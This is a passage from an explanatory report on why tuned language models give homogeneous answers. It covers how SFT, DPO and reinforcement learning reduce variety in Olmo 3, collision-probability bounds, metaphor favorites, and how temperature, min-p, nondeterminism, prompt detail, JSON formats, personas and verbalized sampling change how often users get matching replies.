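Two versions of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data, and the amount of variety lost at each stage differed greatly between them. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety as the average embedding distance between replies. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

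| Task | Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Stories | Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| | Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| TruthfulQA | Think | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21% |
| | Instruct | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | Think | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33% |
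| | Instruct | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |

These figures help to explain why other researchers disagree. On TruthfulQA, the only set of questions in Liu's comparison of stages, the Instruct version lost little of its variety at SFT and nearly half at DPO. On stories, general requests and questions on contested topics, it lost far more at SFT. The stage that appears to cause most of the narrowing in this model therefore depends on the prompts used to test it.

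How much variety a training stage removes also depends on the stages before it. DPO removed 23 percent of the base model's variety from Instruct but only 4 percent from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to SFT, which had left Think with little variety to lose. Both versions ended up with about a third of the base model's variety.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think lost so much variety at SFT because two other language models had written its example answers. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Its SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. That model had kept 38 percent of the base model's variety, and the second round of SFT raised this to 62 percent. SFT can therefore either reduce or increase variety. The cause of the recovery is less certain, because the two sets of examples differed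 in more than the number of sources. For instance, Instruct's examples left out the written reasoning and included requests to use software tools.

When the Olmo developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, the resulting models kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average. But most of them hardly improved on the base model. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think, and their stories were about as good as the base model's. Training that changes a model's answers so little is unlikely to make them much more uniform. By contrast, in Instruct, where reinforcement learning came last, it removed variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's on the same math problems.

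### Variety that consisted of mistakes

Tuning also removes wrong answers, which reduces variety without harming users. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues compared variety among all replies with variety among the correct ones. If tuning only removed errors, correct replies would be as varied after tuning as before.

The share of the loss explained by removing wrong answers varied widely by task. It was only about 17 percent on requests with strict format rules, such as a minimum number of words. It was between 36 and 43 percent on math problems and 62 percent on one set of programming problems. On another set of programming problems, which the base model rarely solved, it was more than 90 percent.

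Stories have no correct answer, so this calculation can't be applied to them, but they still differ in quality. GPT-4.1 mini, used as the judge, rated the tuned versions' stories above the base model's in 97 percent of comparisons. Some of the base model's variety may have come from incoherent stories.

Think's written reasoning might also make its answers more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the model answer without it, and concluded that variety did not recover. That holds for the stories, where the average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.25, still far below the base model's 0.54. But on their three summarization tasks, variety roughly doubled. The summaries also got worse, so part of that increase may again come from poor answers.

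### Restoring variety with human answers

Skobelev and colleagues argue that SFT has no built-in tendency to make a model repetitive. They consider a model trained on a sample of answers from some population and ask how its collision probability would compare with the population's, on average over many training runs. For exact matches, the difference is the sum of three terms:

average *C* of the model − *C* of the population = variance + squared bias + alignment

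Variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from one training run to the next. Bias is the difference between the model's average probability for an answer and the population's, and the second term is the sum of these squared differences. The variance and squared-bias terms can never be negative, so they can only make the model more repetitive. The alignment term is twice the sum of each answer's bias multiplied by its probability in the population. It is positive if training shifts probability towards answers that are common in the population, and negative if training shifts it away from them.

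For example, suppose 70 percent of people answer yes to a question and 30 percent answer no, so *C* is 0.58. A model from one training run says yes 70 percent of the time, and a model from another says yes 50 percent of the time. The average is 60 percent, so the bias is −0.1 for yes and +0.1 for no. Variance and squared bias are each 0.02. Alignment is 2 × (0.7 × −0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1), or −0.08. The three terms add up to −0.04, so the models have an average *C* of 0.54 and their answers are more varied than the people's.

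Skobelev and colleagues tested this by training 20,000 small models on samples from two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the least data, but too repetitive at most larger sample sizes. Models that started with a strong preference for a few common tokens had an *R* of about 4.5 with the smallest samples. Limited data can therefore make a model's output too varied or too repetitive, but in these tests it was usually too repetitive.

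The team also proved a limit on how far the model's collision probability can be from the population's:

|*C* of the model − *C* of the population| ≤ √KL

KL here is the average of log(human probability / model probability) over the answers people give. SFT minimizes a penalty equal to this KL plus an amount that depends only on the population, so a model close to the lowest possible penalty must also have a collision probability close to the population's.

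In the proof, *C* is an average score over pairs of answers, with each score between 0 and 1. The model's average and the population's average can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL for pairs. Since the two answers in a pair are independent, the KL for pairs is twice the KL for single answers, so the bound is √KL for single answers.

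If KL is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. This limit is informative for a survey question on which two people agree half the time, because *R* must then be between 0.8 and 1.2. It is much less informative for dog names. If two owners agree only 3 percent of the time, the model's *C* could be as high as 0.13, which would put *R* above 4. For long texts the limit is usually uninformative, because KL adds up over the tokens. A 200-token reply with a KL of 0.01 per token has a total KL of 2, so the limit is the square root of 2, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

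They then trained four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the listed answers. All four models were already tuned chatbots, so this experiment tests whether further SFT can restore variety, not whether the original tuning removed it. Before the new training, three had a median *R* between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1.

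After about 3,000 examples, the median *R* was within 10 percent of 1 for every model on every survey. With fewer examples, training sometimes moved *R* further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B reached 2.2 on one survey before coming back down. The models' answers also moved closer to people's, with the median total variation distance falling from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. For respondents whose answers were kept out of training, the median *R* was also close to 1, between 1.01 and 1.08.

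On programming problems, before SFT, two of the same four models (both Gemma) were more repetitive than humans and the other two (both Qwen) were more varied, with median values of *R* between 0.74 and 1.64. SFT on human programs moved all four closer to the human level of 1. Some of the Qwen models' initial extra variety may have come from programs that didn't work, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed the tests for their problem.

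These results are compatible with a large loss of variety at SFT in commercial chatbots. SFT makes a model more like whatever produced its examples. The survey examples came from many people answering the same questions, while those for Olmo's Think version came from two language models. If those two models often repeated themselves, a model that imitated them perfectly would too, and training it on more of their answers would not change that.

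### Creating, revealing and amplifying a favorite answer

Tuning could cause collisions in three ways. It might create a favorite answer that the base model would hardly ever have given. It might reveal a favorite that the base model already had but gave only under certain prompts. Or it might make an existing favorite even more likely. Fortier and colleagues tested all three possibilities on metaphors.

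In one experiment, researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general example answers, which contained no requests for metaphors, and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about time or mentioned a river. They then asked the trained model for 100 metaphors about time. In the version of the experiment that adjusted all of the model's weights, 57 percent of the metaphors compared time to a river. The examples had taught the model the format but not this comparison, which most likely came from pre-training.

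Adding a single example that compared time to a river raised the share of river metaphors from 57 to 90 percent. When the added example compared time to a sandwich instead, none of the 100 metaphors used that comparison. Results were similar for four other subjects, where the unusual comparisons were also foods, such as a cupcake for nostalgia. In a separate test, the model did adopt the sandwich comparison once the training data contained the same example five to seven times. SFT can therefore create a favorite, but it amplifies an existing one much more easily.

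The failed food examples still had an effect. After the cupcake example, the share of nostalgia metaphors that used the usual comparison, a photograph, fell from 79 to 32 percent. The leading comparison also became less common for the other four subjects, though by as little as 4 points. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may not directly solve the problem. These declines suggest that it could help, since one unusual example seems to have weakened the leading comparison without replacing it. The evidence covers only five subjects and one base model, so a useful next step would be to test whether a few hundred unusual examples can make a model's answers more varied.

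Base models can also strongly favor one answer without any tuning. When Fortier and colleagues gave a base model only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the continuations varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87 percent of the Llama base model's continuations compared time to a river. Olmo's and Qwen's base models compared it to a thief 85 and 76 percent of the time, respectively.

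Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. After three well-known metaphors, 82 percent of the continuations used a river and 17 percent a thief, for a *C* of about 0.70. This is close to the 0.73 for tuned models' replies that gave a single metaphor for time. After three less conventional metaphors, the river's share fell to 27 percent and *C* was below 0.2. The base model's variety therefore depended on the preceding text, so there was no single level for tuning to reduce.

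This is good evidence that tuning partly reveals favorites, but two things complicate it. Recent base models may have learned from chatbot-written text, so their favorites could come from the tuning of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues raise a related possibility to explain why Qwen's base model needed less prompting than the others. The favorite can also change during tuning, which sharpening alone would not explain. Olmo's base model preferred a thief when prompted like a chatbot, but the sample replies from its tuned versions all use a river. The prompts differed, though, so their wording may account for some of the change.

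People who type an ordinary request into a tuned model get matching answers more often than the base model's range would suggest, whether tuning created the favorite answer or brought out one the base model already had. In that sense the third premise is well supported, although the size of the effect varies greatly between models and no single training stage is always the cause. Developers need to know which of the two happened, because it affects which remedies can work. Deleting every mention of rivers from the SFT data would not have helped in the metaphor experiment, because the 30 added metaphors contained none.

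## What temperature and other sampling settings change

Users can't undo a chatbot's training, but whoever runs the model can often change how the software draws tokens from the resulting probabilities. If raising the temperature made matches rare, homogenization would be easy to fix. The fourth premise, that the matching persists under the settings and prompts of real use, therefore depends partly on how much changing these settings can reduce it.

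### The effect on a single token

Dividing a model's scores by a temperature *T* before softmax has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the power is 1/2, so we take their square roots, which are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing these by their total of 1.349 gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

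| Temperature | Probabilities | *C* | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.55 | 1.8 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes a match about a third less likely, but two users still get the same token more than half the time. Temperature never changes how the model ranks the tokens by probability, so the most likely token is the same at every temperature. However high the temperature, *C* could not fall below 1/3 here, because there are only three tokens.

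### Why wording changes more easily than ideas

Temperature applies to each token separately, and most tokens in a reply affect only its wording. Suppose a metaphor has one token that decides the comparison, such as "river", and 20 that decide how to phrase it, each with the three probabilities above. At a temperature of 1, two replies make the same comparison 82 percent of the time and phrase it identically 1.8 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2, they make the same comparison 55 percent of the time but phrase it identically only about six times in a million. A higher temperature can therefore eliminate nearly all exact collisions while idea collisions remain common.

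Higher temperatures also make output less coherent, because at any given point a huge number of the tokens in a model's vocabulary would make no sense. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the only suitable token has a probability of 99.9 percent, and 100,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. The chance of picking an unsuitable token rises to 32 percent at a temperature of 1.5 and 91 percent at 2. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, but raising the temperature far enough still turns their output into nonsense.

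Experiments also show that temperature affects wording more than content. Karouzos and colleagues changed a base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and its top-p from 0.7 to 0.95. Variety fell by 18 percent on a measure of wording, but by only 3 percent on a measure of meaning. The higher top-p probably offset part of the loss, so lowering the temperature alone might have had a larger effect. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models for numerical ratings and found that higher temperatures mainly changed the format and length of the replies, and the ratings stayed largely the same. At a temperature of 1.5, models with downloadable weights broke the required format so often that the researchers had to skip more than 70 percent of the replies.

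### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Top-p and min-p both remove unlikely tokens before the draw. In the three-token example at a temperature of 1, the leading token has a probability of 0.9, so a top-p of 0.9 would remove the other two tokens and raise *C* from 0.82 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the same top-p would keep the first two tokens and raise *C* from 0.55 to 0.63.

A top-p of 0.9 can therefore cause collisions that the model's own probabilities would not. Jiang and colleagues used that setting with a temperature of 1.0 for their main Hivemind results, and described the combination as highly random. Part of the similarity they measured may come from the cut-off, and without it the same models might have produced somewhat more varied outputs at the same temperature.

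Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With min-p at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05 when the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, and 0.099 when it has 0.99. The rule therefore allows more alternatives when several tokens are plausible than when one is much more likely than the rest.

If the software applies the temperature first, a token survives when its original probability is at least min-p raised to the power *T* times the leading token's. For a min-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, that multiplier is 0.1², or 1 percent. All three tokens in the first example would survive, but none of the 100,000 unsuitable tokens in the second would. This lets developers use high temperatures without producing nonsense. At these settings, though, the output can't vary at a point where the leading token is more than 100 times as likely as every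 alternative.

### The dispute over min-p

Jiang and colleagues tested whether min-p would make replies to the Hivemind requests more varied. They set it to 0.1, raised the temperature to 2.0 and removed the top-p limit. Fewer pairs of replies had an embedding similarity above 0.9, but 81 percent still scored above 0.7 and 61 percent above 0.8. In the original version of their paper, they concluded that the problem needed to be addressed in training.

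*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* gives three objections to this conclusion:

- The failure of one sampling method says nothing about other changes that people can make without retraining a model, such as rewording the prompt.
- Jiang and colleagues did not show that any change to training would reduce the similarity.
- The result is informative only if min-p normally increases variety. An earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's own developers found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the trade-off between them.

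The first objection is the most important, and other research supports it. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced about as much variety as one reasoning in English at 2.0. The second objection is correct about this paper, but the DARLING experiments showed that changing the training can help.

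The 81 percent is also less striking against the stricter baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, because 54 to 61 percent of pairs with different ideas also score above 0.7.

In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues call sampling methods and similar measures "an important part of the solution". They now favor changes to training because these would protect variety by default, without users having to choose and configure a method. This is a reasonable argument about who should be responsible for variety, and it doesn't depend on the min-p result.

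### Tests of higher temperatures

Raising the temperature adds less variety when the model's answers are already concentrated on a few responses. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret language, took 20 samples at each temperature setting and found that models' answers hardly changed between 0.0 and 2.0, because nearly all the probability was already on one response.

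Irregular ran its main password test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave one password 18 times in 50, at a temperature of 0.7. Ten more runs at 1.0, the highest the model accepts, produced nine different passwords, and only the most common password from the main test appeared twice. This sample is too small to show whether the higher temperature reduced repetition. If that password's probability were still 36 percent, it would appear no more than twice in ten runs about a quarter of the time. The template clearly persisted, since five of the ten passwords began with the same four characters as the most common one, compared with 26 of the original 50.

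Deng and colleagues tested whether a higher temperature would make GPT-4o's ideas for fitness products as varied as people's. A set of 990 GPT-4o ideas covered 89 combinations of fitness area, psychological need and product form at a temperature of 1.0, and 97 at 1.5. The same number of human ideas covered 209, so raising the temperature to 1.5 closed about 7 percent of the gap. At 2.0, the output was often too garbled to categorize.

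A newer model responded more strongly. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning turned off, eight times on each of 480 problems with checkable solutions.

| Temperature | Problems solved at least once | Distinct solutions per problem | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 0.67 | 62.1% |
| 1 | 75.2% | 0.96 | 59.1% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 1.15 | 55.9% |

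Part of the gain in distinct solutions came from solving more problems. For each problem that the model solved at least once, the average number of distinct solutions rose from about 1.03 to 1.44, so eight attempts still mostly repeated one approach. Even so, losing about six percentage points of accuracy is a small drawback for a user who wants alternatives and can check them. For Grok 4.3, however, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 on 120 problems did not clearly change the number of distinct solutions, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

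*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that temperature can vary ideas as well as wording. Models worked through creative tasks step by step, and the researchers sampled ten possible continuations at each step and grouped them by meaning. In the models tested, the continuations were spread more widely across the groups at higher temperatures. In a separate check, this measure of spread agreed moderately well with people's judgments of which model had the broader range of ideas, so the increase is unlikely to be only rephrasing. However, the models always continued from the most probable option, so the test doesn't show how much complete stories or plans would differ.

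More variety is also not always better. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the variety of its training data. At that setting, less of its output resembled the real continuations in the data, and an independent language model gave the output a lower probability than the real text. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of models that respond to one another, outputs within a run generally varied most in meaning at intermediate temperatures.

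### Different replies at a temperature of zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text. Irregular got the same password in all ten runs at this setting. Longer replies are less consistent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and getting 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times.

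The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the replies diverge from there.

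One user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, although not on what they write. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the calculations with versions whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased generation time from 26 seconds to 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the chips also matter, and that the problem is worse in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

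This accidental variation does little to reduce homogenization. Judging by the counts, two Feynman replies picked at random would match in full between about 1 and 8 percent of the time. But all 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and the first difference was whether they gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City".

### Who can change the settings

A service may ignore the temperature that a developer requests. Parikh repeated the one-word census at a requested temperature of zero and found that 58 of the 105 models gave noticeably fewer distinct answers. The other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward, did not. The setting may still have taken effect for some of these, because a lower temperature barely changes the output of a model that already gives the same answer nearly every time.

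WizardLM-2 changed the most. Its average surprisal fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of any model at that setting. Much of its variety had come from sampling less likely answers, while its most likely answers were mostly the same as other models'.

A developer's access to sampling settings can also depend on how they use the model. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting, yet the researchers who gave it 480 problems were able to change its temperature. The setting probably works only when reasoning is turned off, as it was in the 480-problem test.

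People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can choose any sampling settings. Users of a chatbot's website or app usually can't set temperature, top-p or min-p, so the provider decides how much randomness goes into their replies. They can still change the prompt.

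## How the wording and detail of a prompt change the rate

Describing the dog when asking for a dog name has two opposite effects on how often users get the same answer. Fewer names suit a detailed description, so users who send the same description match more often. But users with different dogs write different descriptions, and users with different prompts usually match less often.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model asked for a dog's name gives "Luna" half the time and otherwise picks evenly from 99 other names. Two users who send this request match 25 percent of the time. Now suppose every owner mentions the dog's breed, and there are ten equally common breeds, each with its own ten names. For each breed, the model gives one favorite half the time and otherwise picks evenly from the other nine. Two owners of the same breed match 28 percent of the time. But only a tenth of all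 pairs own the same breed, and owners of different breeds never match, so the rate across all owners falls to 2.8 percent.

The match rate fell only because the model no longer favored the same name for every user. If it had chosen evenly among 100 names before, two users would have matched 1 percent of the time. Ten breeds, each with ten equally likely names of its own, would have left that rate unchanged (a tenth of a tenth).

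Detail can even lower the rate among people who send the same prompt, if it rules out the most common answer. An owner who adds "but not Luna" would get one of 99 equally likely names. Real models may spread their remaining answers less evenly. In the one-word census, models that didn't give the most common answer tended to give the second most common, so excluding the first may only replace it with the second.

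### From one prompt to a population of users

To combine the two effects, let *w*ᵢ be the share of users who send prompt *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ the chance that a reply to prompt *i* matches a reply to prompt *j*. The chance that two users picked at random get matching replies is an average over all pairs of prompts:

user-to-user rate = Σ *w*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ × *M*ᵢⱼ

When both users send the same prompt, *M* is that prompt's own *C*.

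In another invented example, 20 percent of users send one bare prompt with a *C* of 0.5, and all other pairs of users match at a rate of 0.02. Both users send the bare prompt in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of pairs. The user-to-user rate is therefore 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.02, or about 0.039. Testing the bare prompt alone would give a rate 13 times as high. That 4 percent of pairs produces half of all matches. If 40 percent of users sent the bare prompt, the overall rate would rise to 0.097.

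The rate at which two users get exactly the same output cannot exceed the average match rate for repeated draws from each prompt, weighted by how many people send that prompt. This holds for the same reason that users of a single model match at least as often, on average, as users of randomly picked models. Repeated draws therefore give an upper limit on the rate among real users, but only if researchers test the prompts people send, in the proportions they send them. Testing only short, bare requests may overstate that limit.

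### How often people send the same request

The formula requires the probability that two users send equivalent prompts, which researchers do not appear to have published. Studies of chat logs and caching instead report the share of prompts that have a duplicate somewhere in the collection.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyzed 197,217 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20 percent. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

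A 20 percent loss can occur with very different match rates between users. A month with 40,000 prompts, 8,000 of them duplicates, has about 800 million pairs of prompts. If each duplicate repeats a different prompt, 8,000 pairs match, or about one in 100,000. If all the duplicates repeat a single prompt, about 4 percent of pairs match.

Many duplicates also come from software. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sampled 13,197 prompts from WildChat, the public collection of chats behind the Hivemind requests, and counted 5.8 percent as exact duplicates and 31 percent as near-duplicates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes large batches of templated requests for tasks such as translation. Another log contains the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt"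 almost 1,000 times. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) discarded such repeats because people were unlikely to have typed them.

Companies that reuse stored replies to save computing costs have a reason to measure repetition, but their figures mix different people's requests with one person's repeats. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) reports that 23 percent of the queries to a data-analysis tool with 127 users were nearly identical to a stored one, but some of those users were probably repeating themselves. *MeanCache* (2024) found that about 31 percent of ChatGPT queries resembled an earlier query from the same person. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) describes a system tested on a web search log that combines different people's queries. It could answer about 7 percent of them from storage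 while keeping wrong answers below 1 percent of all queries. Search queries are a poor guide to creative requests, however, because many are searches for facts.

A whole log also covers too broad a population. Two random ChatGPT users rarely want the same thing, but any effect on dog names depends on the people who ask for dog names, whose prompts probably overlap much more. A useful study would collect requests from people who all had the same task, then sample replies to each request.

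### Chat markers and data formats

Besides adding hidden instructions, chat software wraps each message in a template of markers showing where the user's turn starts and ends and where the reply should begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small tuned models the same instructions with and without this template. Replies varied more without it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories from one collection, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between its replies, from 0.19 to 0.38.

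Yun and colleagues found that removing only part of the template added less variety than using the bare instruction. They tested one version that replaced the markers with meaningless ones and another that kept only plain-text labels for the two speakers. The result agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that a chatbot-style opening can bring out a base model's most common metaphor. However, without the template a tuned model may go back to continuing text as a base model does, and some of the added variety could come from replies that don't follow the instruction.

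People who use a chatbot's website can't remove the template. It affects all of them equally, and tests that send prompts through a chat interface already include its effect.

Software that uses a language model often asks for answers in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated 31 prompts from the one-word census with an added request to reply only in JSON. Average surprisal across the 44 models fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so the models agreed with one another more. When the prompt asked for any word, the share of "serendipity" answers rose from 41 to 64 percent.

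XML, another format that developers often request from models, had a similar effect. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly less conventional. Parikh suspects the main cause is training models to use software tools, which usually involves JSON or XML.

JSON has a smaller effect on users of a single model. Average self-distinctness, which reflects variety within one model, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39, although DeepSeek v3.2's fell from 0.56 to 0.42. JSON therefore mostly moved models towards answers that other models already favored.

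The requested format can also affect whether users of the same model get the same answer. GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" all 20 times it was asked for a fruit in ordinary chat, but "apple" all 20 times it was asked to answer in JSON. Two users would therefore match only if they used the same format. If half of all requests used each format, the user-to-user rate would be 50 percent, compared with 100 percent if everyone used the same one.

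### Random words and assigned personas

Ordinary variation in phrasing would reduce much of the homogenization if any difference between prompts were enough to give users different outputs. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, tested an extreme case by putting an unrelated random word in front of requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors." They sent each of 100 such requests 100 times, with a new random word each time, and counted the different items across all the lists.

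For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the median number of different items per request rose from 18 to 35. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose only from 16 to 18. Since each list has ten items, 100 users of Claude would still have received almost the same list. Using up to ten random words with Gemma did not increase variety more than using one. These models are old, but the result for Claude suggests that prompt differences unrelated to the request may do little to give users different outputs.

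Prompt differences that bear on the request can change the rate much more. In their experiments with fitness products, Deng and colleagues also gave each of 99 GPT-4o sessions a different persona and told the model to generate ideas from that person's perspective. One set of personas consisted of well-known fitness entrepreneurs, and the other was drawn at random from a public collection of 200,000 ordinary characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

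The table compares these sessions with people and with GPT-4o sessions that had no persona. The middle column shows the average share of the three features (area of fitness, psychological need and product form) that two first ideas have in common. The last column shows the average number of new categories each further idea added within a session.

| Source of ideas | Matching features in first ideas | New categories per further idea |
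|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 48% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, entrepreneurs | 28% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 22% | 0.88 |

Ordinary personas brought *R* for first ideas down from about 2.4 to 1.1. Deng and colleagues suggest that these personas worked better than those of famous entrepreneurs because texts often mention famous founders together, so the model associates them with similar ideas. But an ordinary persona also narrowed the range of ideas within its session, because the model kept returning to that character's interests.

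To counter this, the researchers added a revision step in a second study. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, then expanded them into full ideas. With this step and ordinary personas, the model's ideas covered 240 combinations of the three features across 83 sessions, compared with 196 for ideas from 83 people. Without personas, the step raised GPT-4o's count from 85 to 152. Ideas from people who received similar revision instructions covered 184 combinations, slightly fewer than ideas from people who did not.

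The model can therefore produce more variety than a group of people, at least on this measure, which does not include product quality. The gain over personas alone was smaller when the model wrote its ideas one at a time. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary personas gave less varied first ideas than they had with GPT-4o and no longer beat the entrepreneurs on that measure.

These results also depended on someone assigning a different persona to each session. If all 99 users had told the model to think like Steve Jobs, their prompts would again have been nearly identical. Chatbot users don't coordinate their personas, but a service could assign different ones behind the scenes. Personal details stored in a chatbot's memory might have a similar effect, though a stored fact about someone's job is a weaker cue than an instruction to adopt that person's point of view.

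### Asking for variety

Users can also ask for variety directly. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, the user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, and the user or a program then draws one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. Suppose every user got the same five, with stated probabilities of 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 percent. If each user drew a joke according to those probabilities, *C* would be about 0.25. If they all took the first joke, *C* would be 1.

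The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be necessary, as much of the benefit may come from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage score was 93 percent for the plain request and 78 percent for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, while Llama 8B's scores were 92 and 89 percent.

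Asking for one original answer has a smaller effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for metaphors about 12 subjects, using 15 models. One asked for a metaphor without clichés, and another told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the replies that a labeling model could classify fell from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent.

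The rewordings clearly changed the text, but the evidence that the models drew on a wider range of ideas is weaker. The effective number of ideas, which the team calculated differently from 1/*C*, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant (the lowest *p*-value was 0.39). The share of replies that the labeling model couldn't classify also rose, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, which makes the comparison less certain. By contrast, one measure of how many dimensions the embeddings occupied more than tripled for the prompt that told the model to act as a poet.

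Asking for something unusual can't fully separate users' outputs. Two people who both ask for this are still sending the same prompt, and the model may produce one unusual answer more often than others. Even when Schaeffer and colleagues asked for originality, about a third of the replies they could classify shared one idea.

Teachers who use models to write exercises would face a similar limit. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written math problems and essay feedback with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by experienced teachers. It tested Verbalized Sampling and a prompt asking for 20 replies representing "diverse instructional values". For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these prompts reduced average embedding similarity by 28 percent, but similarity was still 27 percent higher than for the human material.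 For the models with downloadable weights, the reduction was about 12 percent.

Prompting for variety lowered Gemini's similarity score on math problems from 0.54 to 0.34, about the same as the human score of 0.35. But across the models in the study, much of the new variety was superficial, such as a wider range of numbers. Problems that required only calculation made up 49 percent of the curriculum, 81 percent of the models' problems under a plain prompt, and 64 percent under the variety prompt. Two problems written under the variety prompt would therefore both be calculations at least 41 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for two problems from the curriculum. Problems that asked students to analyze someone's reasoning were still rare.

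These prompts produced 20 replies at a time, so some of the pairs Tan and colleagues compared probably came from the same list. Two teachers who each requested a list might therefore see more overlap than the averages show.

### Why users who say little get the default answer

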